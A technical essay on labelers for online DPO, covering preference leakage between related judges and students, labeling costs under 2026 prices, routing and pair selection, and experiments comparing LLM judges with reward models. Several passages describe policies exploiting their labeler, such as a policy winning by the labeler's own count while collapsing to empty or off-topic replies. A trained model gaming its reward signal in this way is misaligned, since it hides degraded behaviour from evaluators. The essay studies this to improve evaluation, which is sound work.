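A policy trained on a judge's labels learns the judge's preferences. If the same judge compares the new policy with the old one, it scores the resulting changes as improvements. Suppose the judge adds 1.0 to the log-odds that a response with a list beats one without. If the old policy uses lists 20% of the time, the new one always does, and the answers are otherwise equally good, the new policy wins about 68% of the comparisons.

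The same problem arises when the judge is related to the model it evaluates. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned small "student" models on responses that GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3 70B had written to the same 30,000 prompts, then had the large models judge the students against each other. The leakage score is the percentage by which a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of that win rate and another judge's win rate for the same student. On Arena-Hard, with Qwen2.5 14B as the student, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 37%, equivalent to each judge preferring its own student in 69% of comparisons. Leakage was greater for smaller students and for students trained on a larger share of the related model's responses.

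These students learned from whole responses, not preference labels, so the figures don't carry over directly to DPO. But in online DPO, the labeler also shapes the policy's style through the responses it prefers.

GPT-4o and Llama scored only 1% on the same test, but this doesn't mean that either would be an unbiased evaluator of the other's student. The score compares two judges, so it is near zero whenever they have the same preferences, even if people would disagree with both. Using an evaluator from another company is therefore useful but not sufficient. Guo and colleagues labeled with PaLM 2 and evaluated with Gemini Pro to reduce this risk, but Google made both models. Their human comparisons are stronger evidence. Hahm and colleagues used GPT-4.1 for both the labels and the win rates, and checked only the labels against people.

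A clean evaluation needs at least a few hundred human comparisons and an evaluator that neither labeled the pairs nor supplied training data for the labeler. It should also report average response length before and after training, and include tasks with checkable answers. Snorkel's PairRM policy, for example, got worse at mathematics while its win rate on chat doubled. Computing the new policy's win rate under the labeler is also useful. If that rate is 80% and the rate under human judges is 60%, the policy has probably learned something that only the labeler rewards.

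## What it costs to label a round

Many of the remedies for bias have a judge read the same pair again, in the other order or as part of a panel. Each extra reading adds to the bill, which depends on five quantities: the number of prompts $N$, the responses per prompt $k$, the prompt length $p$, the response length $q$, and the length $i$ of the judge's instructions. Lengths are in tokens. If $o$ is the number of orders, the labelers read

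$$T_{\text{scalar}} = N k\,(p+q), \qquad T_{\text{pairs}} = N\,\frac{k(k-1)}{2}\,o\,(i+p+2q)$$

The first total grows in proportion to the number of responses and the second with roughly its square.

### One round of 20,000 prompts

Suppose a round has 20,000 prompts of 300 tokens each, with two 500-token responses per prompt. A scalar reward model processes 40,000 texts of 800 tokens, or 32 million tokens. A judge processes 1,300 tokens per pair, excluding instructions, which makes 26 million tokens if it sees the responses in one order and 52 million if it sees them in both. With one order, the judge processes fewer tokens than the reward model because the prompt appears only once per pair.

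With five responses per prompt, scalar scoring rises to 80 million tokens. Judging all ten pairs for each prompt in both orders takes 520 million.

Oh and colleagues used a short judge prompt for general instruction following, about 110 words or roughly 150 tokens. It names five criteria and asks for a single digit, which the judge returns in a fixed format of about 10 tokens. Counting the prompt and the reply raises the two-response total to 58 million tokens and the five-response total to 580 million.

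A pairwise ranker makes just as many comparisons, but each takes much less compute. PairRM reads at most 412 tokens of each response, so comparing the ten pairs in both orders takes about 450 million tokens. PairRM has a twentieth of the parameters of an 8-billion-parameter model, so this is roughly as much computation as processing 22 million tokens with the larger model, or about a quarter of what the scalar model needs. However, PairRM cuts off the last 88 tokens of a 500-token response.

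### Prices in autumn 2026

In autumn 2026, OpenAI charged $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra, a frontier model, according to its price list, *Flagship models*. The small GPT-6 Luna cost $0.10 and $0.50.

The reward model's cost estimate assumes that a data-center GPU rents for $3 an hour, also in autumn 2026, and processes 10,000 tokens per second with an 8-billion-parameter model. A well-tuned setup may be several times faster. Under these assumptions, the round costs about $2.70 with two responses and $6.70 with five. The table gives the judges' prices for the same round.

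| What the judge does | Responses per prompt | Input tokens | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compares one pair in one order | 2 | 29 million | $3 | $240 |
| Compares one pair in both orders | 2 | 58 million | $6 | $480 |
| The same, with 300 tokens of reasoning | 2 | 58 million | $12 | $960 |
| Scores each response alone | 5 | 95 million | $10 | $800 |
| Compares ten pairs in both orders | 5 | 580 million | $60 | $4,800 |
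| The same, with 300 tokens of reasoning | 5 | 580 million | $120 | $9,600 |

Output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens on both models, so 300 tokens of reasoning double the price of a verdict. Reasoning may not be optional with a frontier model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the page for an earlier model in the series, lists reasoning settings from "low" to "max" and none that turns reasoning off. The rows with reasoning are therefore probably more realistic for such models. With 3,000 tokens of reasoning, a verdict would cost 11 times as much as it does without reasoning.

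Response length affects the cost almost as much. If responses grew by 63%, as Snorkel's did over three rounds with PairRM, each comparison would grow from 1,450 to about 2,080 tokens, so a labeler's bias toward longer responses would raise the cost of labeling by 43%. Code can cost even more to label. Chi and colleagues allowed up to 32,768 tokens for each web application. Judging 20,000 pairs of that length in both orders would cost about $260 with GPT-6 Luna and $21,000 with GPT-6.2 Astra, although only about a tenth of their applications reached the limit.

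These prices go out of date quickly. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by roughly 80% at the end of July 2026, to $0.20 for input and $1.20 for output (Axios, *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices*, 2026). Judging the two-response round in both orders would have cost about $60 with that model before the cut and $12 after it. The price with its successor was $6 in autumn.

### A run with a label at every step

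Guo and colleagues needed 2,000 steps for a visible change in behavior. At 128 prompts per step, that is 256,000 prompts, nearly 13 times as many as in the round above. With two responses per prompt, both orders and the same lengths, labeling costs about $34 with the reward model, $77 with GPT-6 Luna and $6,100 with GPT-6.2 Astra. Their longest summarization runs took 12,000 steps, which multiplies each figure by six.

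Reusing labels reduces labeling costs. Oh and colleagues trained for 625 steps on batches of 64 but used each sample for four updates, which implies about 10,000 labeled pairs instead of 40,000. Reuse means training on responses that are a few updates old, which did little harm in the experiment by Lanchantin and colleagues.

### Waiting time and memory

At the assumed speed, a reward model would label the two-response round in 53 minutes on one GPU, or about 7 minutes on eight. With a commercial judge, the provider's limit on tokens per minute for each account usually determines the labeling time. If the limit were 2 million, the two-response round would take 29 minutes and the five-response round almost five hours.

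That delay does little harm between rounds, when the developer can use the GPUs for something else, but it is expensive inside a training step. Each of Guo and colleagues' steps would need 256 judge calls, or about 370,000 tokens, which takes at least 11 seconds under the same limit. Over 2,000 steps, the policy's GPUs would sit idle for more than six hours. With eight GPUs at $3 an hour each, that would cost about $150, twice the price of the labels from GPT-6 Luna. Oh and colleagues measured 8.95 seconds for a whole cycle of sampling responses and updating the policy with randomly chosen pairs, so an 11-second wait would more than double the length of a cycle like theirs. A developer can avoid most of this idle time by training on one batch while the judge labels the next.

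Training in rounds also makes it practical to use discounts for slower processing. OpenAI halves its rates for batch jobs. On its newer models, it also takes 30% off background requests with a two-hour completion window and 40% off those with an eight-hour window. Waiting for labels adds at most a day to a project with three rounds and eight-hour windows, but up to 167 days to one that uses a two-hour window at each of 2,000 steps.

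A local judge has no token limit, but it has to fit in GPU memory. At two bytes per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter reward model takes 16 gigabytes, which fits beside a small policy on one large GPU. A 235-billion-parameter judge takes 470 gigabytes, too much for three of the 141-gigabyte H200 GPUs that Oh and colleagues used. Developers who train in rounds can unload the policy before loading the labeler, so the two don't have to share memory.

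Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, measured the speed of a judge of that size, Qwen3 235B. It scored both responses in a pair on four criteria, with eight calls per pair. It labeled about 12,000 pairs an hour when it returned only a digit per call, and about 800 when it reasoned first. At those speeds, a round of 20,000 pairs would take 1.7 hours without reasoning and 25 hours with it. If the speeds refer to all eight of the project's chips, the round costs about $40 without reasoning and $600 with it, at $3 per chip per hour.

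Reasoning, the slower setting, was also slightly less accurate in their test. The judge gave the higher score to the preferred response in 73.5% of pairs when it reasoned, compared with 76.7% without reasoning and with probability-weighted scores. Reasoning with written scores produced 20,181 answers that the code couldn't parse, about 4% of the calls, and the developer pays for those too.

### What a reward model costs before the first round

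A reward model costs less per round than a language-model judge, but someone has to train it first. If a suitable one is already public, as Skywork-Reward-V2 is, the up-front cost is close to zero and the reward model is the cheapest choice from the first round. Otherwise the developer needs preference pairs to train one.

Human labels are the most expensive. If a person takes a minute per pair and earns $20 an hour, 20,000 labels cost about $6,700, or 33 cents each. Having a model judge a pair in both orders costs 2.4 cents with GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.03 cents with GPT-6 Luna. A minute is optimistic for anything longer than a chat answer. Chi and colleagues trained their reward model on 20,160 votes about web applications, and in the accompanying test set, users spent an average of 230 seconds on the applications before voting. At that pace, the training votes would take nearly 1,300 hours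 and cost about $26,000 at the same wage.

Training is cheap by comparison. One pass over 20,000 pairs covers 32 million tokens and costs about $8, because a training step takes roughly three times the computation of reading the same tokens. Failed runs and tuning add to this.

If the reward model costs $F$ to build and $s$ per round to run, and a judge costs $j$ per round, the reward model becomes cheaper in total after $F/(j-s)$ rounds. The table gives the first round in which the reward model is cheaper in total, assuming the judge answers without reasoning and judges every pair in both orders.

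| Who labels the 20,000 pairs | Up-front cost | Against Luna, 2 responses | Against Astra, 2 responses | Against Luna, 5 responses | Against Astra, 5 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $14 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $488 | 147 | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| People | $6,675 | 2,003 | 14 | 126 | 2 |

Most projects run for three to ten rounds, so a reward model nearly always costs less than a frontier judge, but one trained on new human labels never costs less than a small judge. The 2,003 in the bottom row would have been about 116 before the price cut in July 2026.

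Retraining the reward model delays the point at which it becomes cheaper overall than GPT-6 Luna. Refitting it each round on 2,000 new pairs labeled by GPT-6.2 Astra adds about $49 per round. With two responses per prompt, that alone is more than GPT-6 Luna costs to label the whole round, so the reward model never becomes cheaper. With five responses, it becomes cheaper after about 108 rounds.

The up-front cost $F$ also recurs whenever the criterion changes, so a developer who expects to revise the criterion four times in a project can expect a total up-front cost of $5F$.

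The labelers in these cost comparisons differ in quality. A reward model trained on GPT-6 Luna's verdicts probably won't label as well as GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Distilling a judge into a reward model

The second row of the table is a form of distillation. The expensive judge labels one batch, and a scalar model trained to reproduce its verdicts labels everything after that. Over ten rounds with two responses per prompt, labeling everything with GPT-6.2 Astra would cost $4,800. If it labels only the first round and a reward model trained on those verdicts labels the rest, the total is about $510. Refitting the reward model on 2,000 fresh verdicts in each later round raises the total to about $950, which is about a fifth of the cost of using GPT-6.2 Astra throughout.

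Replacing a language-model judge with a reward model trained on its preferences can make the resulting policy much worse. Guo and colleagues ran online DPO with a reward model trained on PaLM 2-L's preferences and compared it with online DPO in which PaLM 2-L judged each pair directly. Gemini Pro preferred the policy trained with the reward model in less than 30% of comparisons. They attribute this to the reward model staying fixed while the policy's responses changed. They considered retraining it during the run but decided this would complicate the training pipeline too much.

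In that experiment, the reward model was not retrained and did not learn from the policy's own responses. Distilling from the current round's pairs should lose less, because the reward model then trains on responses like those it will judge. Measurements of how much less are hard to find, but a developer can make one by having the judge label 400 pairs from each new round and checking how often the reward model agrees. With GPT-6.2 Astra judging each pair in both orders, that check costs about $10.

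### Choosing which pairs the judge sees

A routing rule can also lower the cost of a round. The reward model scores every response, and the judge labels only the pairs on which the reward model is uncertain. If a fifth of the pairs go to GPT-6.2 Astra, the two-response round costs $99 instead of $480.

Suppose the reward model labels 85% of its high-confidence pairs correctly and 60% of the others, while the judge gets 88% and 75% right. The reward model alone labels 80% of all pairs correctly, routing only the low-confidence pairs to the judge raises that to 83%, and the judge alone reaches 85.4%. Routing corrects 600 labels for $96, or 16 cents each. Sending the remaining pairs to the judge corrects another 480 for $384, or 80 cents each. These numbers are invented, but the second step will usually cost more per corrected label, since a good reward model makes few errors on its high-confidence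 pairs.

In online DPO, the saving depends heavily on how the developer defines "unsure". A natural rule sends a pair to the judge when the reward model gives its preferred response a probability below 75%, meaning a score gap under 1.1. If the gaps are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, as they might be for responses from unrelated models, 42% of pairs go to the judge. If the standard deviation is 0.5, as it might be for two samples from one policy, 97% go and routing saves almost nothing. Sending a fixed share of pairs, such as the fifth with the smallest gaps, avoids this.

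A small gap between two responses' scores can mean that the responses are equally good, in which case the judge's label is of little use, or that the reward model is too inaccurate on such responses to tell them apart. An ensemble helps distinguish these cases. Melikidze and colleagues put several small scoring networks, each initialized with different random weights, on top of a frozen 4-billion-parameter reward model. They use the networks' average as the score and the spread between them as the uncertainty, and refit the networks on the judge's verdicts after each batch of 64 prompts.

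Their pipeline uses this model to choose pairs, while Qwen3 235B still supplies every label. One of their selection rules, DeltaUCB, picks the pair in which one response has the best chance of clearly beating the other under optimistic assumptions. For example, if A scores 1.5 with an uncertainty of 0.5, B scores −0.5 with an uncertainty of 0.5, and C scores 1.0 with an uncertainty of 1.5, the rule sends C and B to the judge, even though A scores higher than C. Raising the first score and lowering the second by their uncertainties gives a gap of 3.5 for C against B, but only 3.0 for A against B.

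With this rule or a similar one that samples scores at random, 5,000 to 10,000 labeled pairs produced a better policy than 60,000 random pairs, averaged over four benchmarks. Having the judge score all 30 candidate responses to each prompt and pairing the best with the worst worked about as well as the two rules but needed 15 times as many judgments.

Sending the judge only the most uncertain pairs did worse than sending it random pairs. The average gain over the starting policy was 0.016 for the uncertain pairs, 0.046 for random pairs and 0.120 for DeltaUCB. A developer who sends the uncertain pairs to the judge should also train on the other pairs, using the reward model's labels, because the uncertain pairs are poor training data on their own.

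Whether using a sixth of the labels saves money depends on who provides them. Generating 30 responses for each of 10,000 prompts takes 180,000 more responses than generating two for each of 60,000 prompts. At 500 tokens each and GPT-6 Luna's output price, the extra responses would cost $45. The 50,000 labels avoided would cost $15 from GPT-6 Luna, $1,200 from GPT-6.2 Astra and nearly $17,000 from people. Selection therefore saves money with human or frontier-model labels, but not with a small judge.

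Selecting which pairs to label may not save money in online DPO. The 30 responses came from 30 different models with between 0.5 and 671 billion parameters, and the two responses in the selected pairs averaged about 4.7 and 2.1 out of 5. Samples from a single policy rarely differ that much. Oh and colleagues tried a selection rule in online DPO, which gave no consistent gain and added 172 seconds of GPU time to each cycle. At $3 an hour, that time costs 14 cents, while having GPT-6 Luna label 64 pairs in both orders costs 2 cents.

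### Cheaper judges and providers' terms

Replacing GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Luna cuts the bill by a factor of 80, far more than routing or selection can. A weaker judge may produce a weaker policy. Tests by Cao and colleagues suggest that the loss in agreement can be small.

Spending more on a single judge gives poor returns. Mahan and colleagues gained less than four points of accuracy by taking a majority vote over 32 explanations. At 300 tokens per explanation, the same vote with GPT-6.2 Astra would raise the cost of the two-response round from $960 to about $16,300, even if the provider charged for the input only once.

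A small trained judge is another option, but the developer will probably have to host it. OpenAI has closed its fine-tuning service to new users, so developers now generally need to start from an open-weight model.

The labels may also come with legal conditions. Commercial providers have generally prohibited customers from using model outputs to develop competing models, and a preference label is an output even when it is a single digit. With distillation, the restriction could matter for both the reward model, which trains on the judge's labels, and the policy, which trains on the reward model's. Terms differ between providers and change over time, so a developer should check the current ones before the first round. Open-weight judges often have simpler terms. Qwen3 235B, for example, has an Apache 2.0 license, which doesn't restrict what its outputs may train.

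## Experiments that change only the labeler

Agreement, bias and cost describe a labeler on its own. To see how a labeler affects a policy, a developer has to train the same starting policy with two labelers and compare the results. Ideally, the prompts, sampling, loss and evaluator stay the same. Four experiments come fairly close to this, but only two used online DPO.

| Experiment | Training | Policy | Labelers | Evaluation |
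|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Online | PaLM 2-XS | PaLM 2-L; a reward model trained on PaLM 2-L's preferences | Gemini Pro |
| Oh and colleagues | Online | Four models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters | Three reward models; three sizes of GPT-5 | The labeler itself; seven benchmarks |
| Melikidze and colleagues | Offline | Tulu 3 8B | Qwen3 235B; Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | General benchmarks |
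| *What Matters in Data for DPO?* | Offline | Tulu 3 8B | An older Skywork reward model; an unnamed LLM judge | General benchmarks |

Tulu 3 8B is a version of Llama 3.1 that the Allen Institute for AI fine-tuned on example answers.

### A judge against a reward model that imitates it

Guo and colleagues trained one policy on labels from PaLM 2-L and another on labels from a reward model distilled from PaLM 2-L. The second policy won less than 30% of its comparisons with the first. Because the reward model had learned its preferences from PaLM 2-L, either it reproduced them poorly from the start or it became less accurate as the policy changed.

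Guo and colleagues favor the second explanation, but the result fits both. Measuring how often the reward model agrees with PaLM 2-L on responses from the beginning and end of training would distinguish the two. A fall in agreement from 85% to 65%, for example, would mean the policy had moved away from the reward model's training data, while 65% throughout would mean the reward model was never good enough.

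An earlier RLAIF run used the same reward model, but with reinforcement learning instead of DPO. Online DPO with the reward model beat RLAIF, and online DPO with PaLM 2-L as the judge beat both. The judge-labeled policy won 82% of its comparisons with RLAIF (log-odds of 1.54) and more than 70% of its comparisons with the policy labeled by the reward model (log-odds of at least 0.85). If these win rates follow the Bradley-Terry model, more than half of the judge-labeled policy's advantage over RLAIF came from changing the labeler, and the rest from replacing reinforcement learning with DPO. The labeler therefore seems to have mattered at least as much as the learning procedure, although Guo and colleagues present the comparison with RLAIF as a test of the procedure alone.

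The evaluation may have favored the policy labeled by the judge, PaLM 2-L. Gemini Pro compared responses using the same prompting technique as PaLM 2-L, so the two models could share preferences that come from the prompt. The judge-labeled policy's longer responses may also have helped it. Human raters picked its summary as the best of four 58% of the time, compared with 3% for RLAIF, but they didn't rate the policy labeled by the reward model. Only Gemini Pro compared the judge-labeled policy directly with the one labeled by the reward model.

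### One loop with four labelers

Oh and colleagues compared labelers that differ much more from each other. They drew prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness and helpfulness dialogues and from UltraFeedback, which covers general requests. They fine-tuned each policy on the preferred answers, then trained it with 625 steps of online DPO that updated only a small set of added weights. Only the labeler, the rule for choosing pairs, and some settings for the GPT-5 judges changed.

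The table gives results for Qwen3-1.7B on harmlessness prompts, with randomly chosen pairs. Each figure is the mean ± standard deviation over three runs. The DeBERTa reward model uses the same encoder as PairRM but scores each response alone.

| Labeler | Win rate against the starting policy, according to that labeler | Change in benchmark accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa reward model | 97.9% ± 1.3 | −5.33 ± 1.50 |
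| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 60.9% ± 3.2 | +1.18 ± 0.14 |
| Beaver reward model, 7B | 60.2% ± 4.9 | +0.02 ± 0.85 |
| GPT-5-mini | 85.1% ± 1.2 | +0.48 ± 0.30 |

DeBERTa, the weakest labeler, has the highest win rate and the largest loss of accuracy. The win rates aren't comparable, because each labeler scored the policy trained on its own labels.

The paper mentions a separate judge for evaluation when it describes the training method, but its description of the metrics has each labeler scoring its own policy. The results fit the second description better, since an independent judge would be unlikely to give a 98% win rate to a policy that had lost so much ability. A fairer design would have each of the four labelers evaluate all four policies. The sixteen win rates would show whether any policy improved according to labelers that weren't used to train it.

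The accuracy changes can be compared directly because every policy took the same seven multiple-choice tests of reading, science and common sense. But these tests only check which answer option the model assigns the highest probability, so they can detect damage to a policy's knowledge but not whether its written answers became safer or more useful. Skywork's gain of 1.18 points therefore doesn't mean that it was the best labeler for harmlessness.

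The comparison with GPT-5-mini may have changed more than the labeler. The published settings for GPT-5 judges include one-fifth of the learning rate used with the reward models and a maximum sequence length twice as long. One passage gives these settings for all GPT-5 judges, while another gives them only for a larger policy. If they applied here, the lower learning rate could account for some of the difference in accuracy.

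### Empty answers and a rising win rate

In one run, Gemma-2B trained on Beaver's labels stopped answering altogether. Oh and colleagues tracked its responses to 16 prompts:

| Training step | Average length (characters) | Empty responses | Win rate according to Beaver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 206 | 0 of 16 | 50% |
| 100 | 97 | 1 of 16 | – |
| 200 | 59 | 10 of 16 | – |
| 300 | 4 | 15 of 16 | – |
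| 500 and later | 0 | 16 of 16 | above 70% |

Beaver's preference for empty replies on a harmlessness dataset looks more like an error on unfamiliar input than like caution. Oh and colleagues call Beaver their safety labeler, but the model they list is the one the Safe RLHF project trained to reward helpfulness. The project trained a separate model to penalize harm. A labeler judging harm could reasonably prefer an empty reply to a harmful one, because an empty reply to a request for harmful content does no harm.

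When both samples are empty, the preferred and rejected responses are the same text, so their gradients in the DPO loss cancel and the pair does nothing to move the policy out of this state. The policy learns only when it happens to write a non-empty response, and it learns the wrong thing if the labeler prefers the empty one. A developer can catch this early by tracking response length and the share of pairs with identical responses. More than half of the sampled responses were empty by step 200, so these metrics would have shown the problem clearly by then.

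Llama-3.2-3B failed differently when trained on DeBERTa's labels. Many of its replies had nothing to do with the prompt. Its reply to a question about what naphthalene does was a claim about an election, and its reply to a question about a wife's smell was a remark about ethnic groups.

None of the three small policies collapsed on harmlessness prompts when GPT-5-mini was the labeler. Its instruction lists completeness and clarity among the criteria, which gives it an explicit reason to reject an empty or irrelevant reply. But Skywork-Reward-V2 receives no instruction and didn't cause a collapse on these prompts either, so written criteria don't seem to be necessary to prevent one.

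### The best labeler depends on the task

The results on the other two tasks contradict what the harmlessness results suggest, that a weak reward model damages the policy and a strong one doesn't. The table gives the change in benchmark accuracy, in points, for the two labelers that Oh and colleagues used on all three tasks with random pairs.

| Task and labeler | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-2B |
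|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, DeBERTa | −11.5 ± 16.0 | −5.3 ± 1.5 | −12.4 ± 14.1 |
| Harmlessness, Skywork | +0.2 ± 0.1 | +1.2 ± 0.1 | +0.3 ± 0.6 |
| Helpfulness, DeBERTa | +2.2 ± 0.9 | +0.8 ± 0.2 | +1.3 ± 0.8 |
| Helpfulness, Skywork | −1.6 ± 4.7 | +0.6 ± 0.7 | +1.3 ± 0.4 |
| UltraFeedback, DeBERTa | +1.1 ± 0.6 | +0.9 ± 0.5 | +1.2 ± 0.7 |
| UltraFeedback, Skywork | −10.4 ± 17.9 | −9.4 ± 15.8 | −9.6 ± 17.1 |

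DeBERTa lowered accuracy only on harmlessness, and Skywork mainly on UltraFeedback, where DeBERTa's policies improved slightly.

For each policy trained with Skywork on UltraFeedback, the large standard deviation most likely comes from one run in three losing about 30 points while the other two barely changed. Changes of −31, 0 and 0 points, for example, have an average of −10.3 and a standard deviation of 17.9, almost exactly the figures for Llama. The same pattern fits the other two policies in that row. The typical policy was therefore fine, but training was unstable.

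This also means that most of the large gaps in the table come from one or two failed runs. The clearest difference between the two labelers is for Qwen3-1.7B on harmlessness, where the gap is 6.5 points, more than seven times its standard error. In that case, all three runs with DeBERTa probably made the model somewhat worse.

The reason for the instability on UltraFeedback isn't clear. The runs with reward models capped sequences at 512 tokens, which may have cut off longer answers. Runs with GPT-5 judges didn't collapse on the same prompts, but they used a larger policy, a lower learning rate and up to 1,024 tokens, so the labeler may not be the reason.

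A labeler's effect also depended on the rule for choosing pairs. With DeBERTa on harmlessness, selecting pairs by the policy's uncertainty and the gap in its own implicit scores reduced the drop for Qwen from 5.3 points to 2.1, and for Gemma from 12.4 to 0.4. On UltraFeedback, the same rule changed DeBERTa's result for Llama from a gain of 1.1 points to a drop of 9.4, again probably because of one failed run. A ranking of labelers from one training setup may therefore not hold in another.

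### Three sizes of GPT-5

Oh and colleagues also changed only the size of the judge. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on UltraFeedback prompts with GPT-5-nano, GPT-5-mini and the full GPT-5 as labelers, and each judge also evaluated the policy trained on its labels. With random pairs, the win rates against the starting policy were 53%, 58% and 55%. Benchmark accuracy changed by +0.3, −0.1 and +0.1 points. Neither measure improved steadily with the size of the judge.

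They take this as a sign that label quality isn't the bottleneck for a capable policy. That may be true, but the experiment had little chance of showing otherwise. Even the labelers preferred the trained policies only slightly more than half the time, so training can't have changed much. When Oh and colleagues selected pairs by uncertainty instead, the win rates were between 49% and 52%, which is essentially no improvement. The runs had 625 steps, while Guo and colleagues needed about 2,000 to see a clear change in behavior.

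The three win rates also come from different evaluators, because each judge evaluated the policy trained on its own labels. The full GPT-5's labels might have produced the best policy, but GPT-5 might also have judged that policy more strictly than GPT-5-mini judged its own. Using the full model to evaluate all three policies would have avoided this problem. Since the three judges belong to one family, they may have given most pairs the same label, which would have made the policies' training nearly identical.

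### Two offline comparisons with opposite results

The two offline experiments compared a reward model with an LLM judge and reached opposite conclusions. Melikidze and colleagues report that labels from Skywork-Reward-V2 significantly degraded the trained models in early experiments, so they used Qwen3 235B instead. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, data selected by a reward model produced better policies than data selected by an LLM judge. Neither paper gives scores for the policies, and both mention the result in an appendix to justify a labeler the researchers had already chosen.

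Benchmark scores don't explain the first result. On RewardBench 2, the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 scored 83.9% and the judge Qwen3 235B scored 74.4%. Most of the reward model's lead came from following precise instructions (66% to 37%) and staying on topic (98% to 79%). The judge was ahead only on factual accuracy and on questions with several equally good answers, by about one and two points. Those leads are too small to account for a significant loss of quality in the policy.

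The second result comes from a test on pairs that the reward model and the judge ranked differently. There were 10,000 of these disputed pairs in a version of UltraFeedback with two responses per prompt, about 24% of the roughly 41,600 prompts in the study's filtered set. If one response in a disputed pair is better, exactly one labeler is right. If the reward model is right in 55% of the disputes, its accuracy over all the pairs is only 2.4 percentage points higher than the judge's. A policy trained on all the pairs might barely show that difference, while one trained only on the disputed pairs would show it much more clearly. The description doesn't make clear which pairs the researchers trained on.

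Several differences between the experiments could explain the disagreement, but some of them can be ruled out:

- **Task, policy and evaluator.** Both papers started from the same Tulu 3 model, used prompts from UltraFeedback, and evaluated with AlpacaEval 2 and tests of mathematics, truthfulness and instruction following. These factors can't explain much.
- **Score scale.** The judge averages scores from 1 to 5, while a reward model's scores have no fixed range. But both studies used the scores only to order responses before DPO, which discards the size of the gap.
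- **Strength of the reward model.** This points the wrong way, because the newer Skywork model lost to a judge and the older one won.
- **Strength of the judge.** This could explain the disagreement. Melikidze and colleagues tested several judges and scoring methods before choosing Qwen3 235B, and averaged its probability-weighted scores on four criteria. The judge in the other study might have been much weaker.
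- **Source of the pairs.** This could also explain it, because Melikidze and colleagues drew on responses from 30 models for each prompt, while the disputed pairs came from a dataset with two responses per prompt.

A labeler's errors matter more when it picks the best of many responses. Suppose true quality and the labeler's error both have a standard deviation of 1. On average, the labeler overrates the winner of two responses by 0.4 and the winner of thirty by 1.4. A flaw in the reward model that hardly matters with two responses could decide many of the winners with thirty.

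Melikidze and colleagues also chose many of their pairs with a model built on a smaller Skywork reward model. If they used it in the early experiments, the model that selected the pairs and the model that labeled them would probably have shared many errors. Qwen3 235B is less likely to make those errors, so it could correct some of them.

### How much depends on the pairs

Melikidze and colleagues also tested several ways of choosing pairs. The table gives the average gain over the starting policy on four benchmarks, as scored by Qwen3 235B on a five-point scale.

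| Pair | Winner's average score | Loser's average score | Gain after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two responses that the selection model expects to be among the best | 4.86 | 4.58 | +0.023 |
| Two random responses | 4.52 | 3.56 | +0.046 |
| Best and worst of 30 | 4.93 | 1.61 | +0.111 |
| Qwen3 32B against Qwen3 0.6B | 4.55 | 2.92 | +0.137 |

The last row used no labeler. The 32-billion-parameter model's response always counted as the winner, whether or not it was better. This rule produced the largest gain with DPO, but its advantage did not hold in two other tests. With the IPO loss, its gain of 0.098 was smaller than the 0.123 from random pairs. A reward model trained on its pairs also improved less on RewardBench 2 (by 0.10) than one trained on random pairs labeled by the judge (by 0.28).

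*What Matters in Data for DPO?* seems to contradict the table. It concludes that the quality of the winner matters much more than the gap between winner and loser. Replacing the best available winners with low-quality ones lowered the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval from 36.5% to 25.8%, while replacing the worst losers with good ones lowered it only to 33.6%. But the top row of the table has excellent winners and one of the smallest gains.

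A result from the same paper helps reconcile them. If winners and losers are independent draws, the policy with the lowest DPO loss is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the probabilities that a response $y$ appears as a winner and as a loser. If winners and losers are nearly alike, the ratio is close to 1 and the policy stays near the reference model, however good the winners are. Once the two groups differ clearly, making the losers worse adds little, and improving the winners helps more.

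The formula also shows why a change of labeler could matter more in online DPO than offline. When one response comes from a 32-billion-parameter model and the other from a 0.6-billion-parameter model, winners and losers differ because the models differ, and most labelers would agree on the winner. In online DPO, both responses come from the same policy, so any systematic difference between winners and losers comes from the labeler.

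DPO then magnifies small differences between labelers, as it did with the preference for bulleted lists. With $\beta = 0.1$, a labeler that picks the list in 55% of otherwise equal pairs can multiply the odds of a list by about 7, and one that picks it in 60% can multiply them by 58. Real training stops well short of these values, but the two policies would still diverge.

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* also tested a form of online DPO in which no labeler compares the policy's samples. The winners were fixed, high-quality responses from the dataset, and the current policy generated only the losers. This did only slightly better than ordinary fine-tuning on the same winners. On UltraFeedback, the length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate was 37.6% with online DPO and 35.8% with fine-tuning. On Open Assistant 2, the rates were 19.0% and 18.7%.

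## How labeler quality limits the gains

A labeler that gets one pair in five wrong may do little more than slow a policy's learning, or it may teach the policy an unwanted behavior. The outcome depends mostly on whether the errors are random or systematic.

### Random errors

Suppose people prefer response A to response B with probability $p$, and a labeler passes on that preference but flips it at random with probability $e$. A gets the label if people prefer A and the labeler doesn't flip, or if they prefer B and it does:

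$$p' = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = e + (1-2e)\,p$$

Kim and colleagues point out that minimizing the DPO loss amounts to fitting the policy's implied preferences to the labels. With enough pairs, the margin between the two responses therefore settles at the log-odds of $p'$ divided by $\beta$:

$$m(A) - m(B) = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\log\frac{p'}{1-p'}$$

With $p = 0.9$ and $e = 0.2$, $p'$ is 0.74 and the log-odds fall from 2.20 to 1.05. At $\beta = 0.1$ the margin falls from 22 to 10.5, so the policy still moves towards A, but only about half as far. The table gives the log-odds for other values.

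| Share of people who prefer A | No errors | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.52 | 1.05 | 0.32 |
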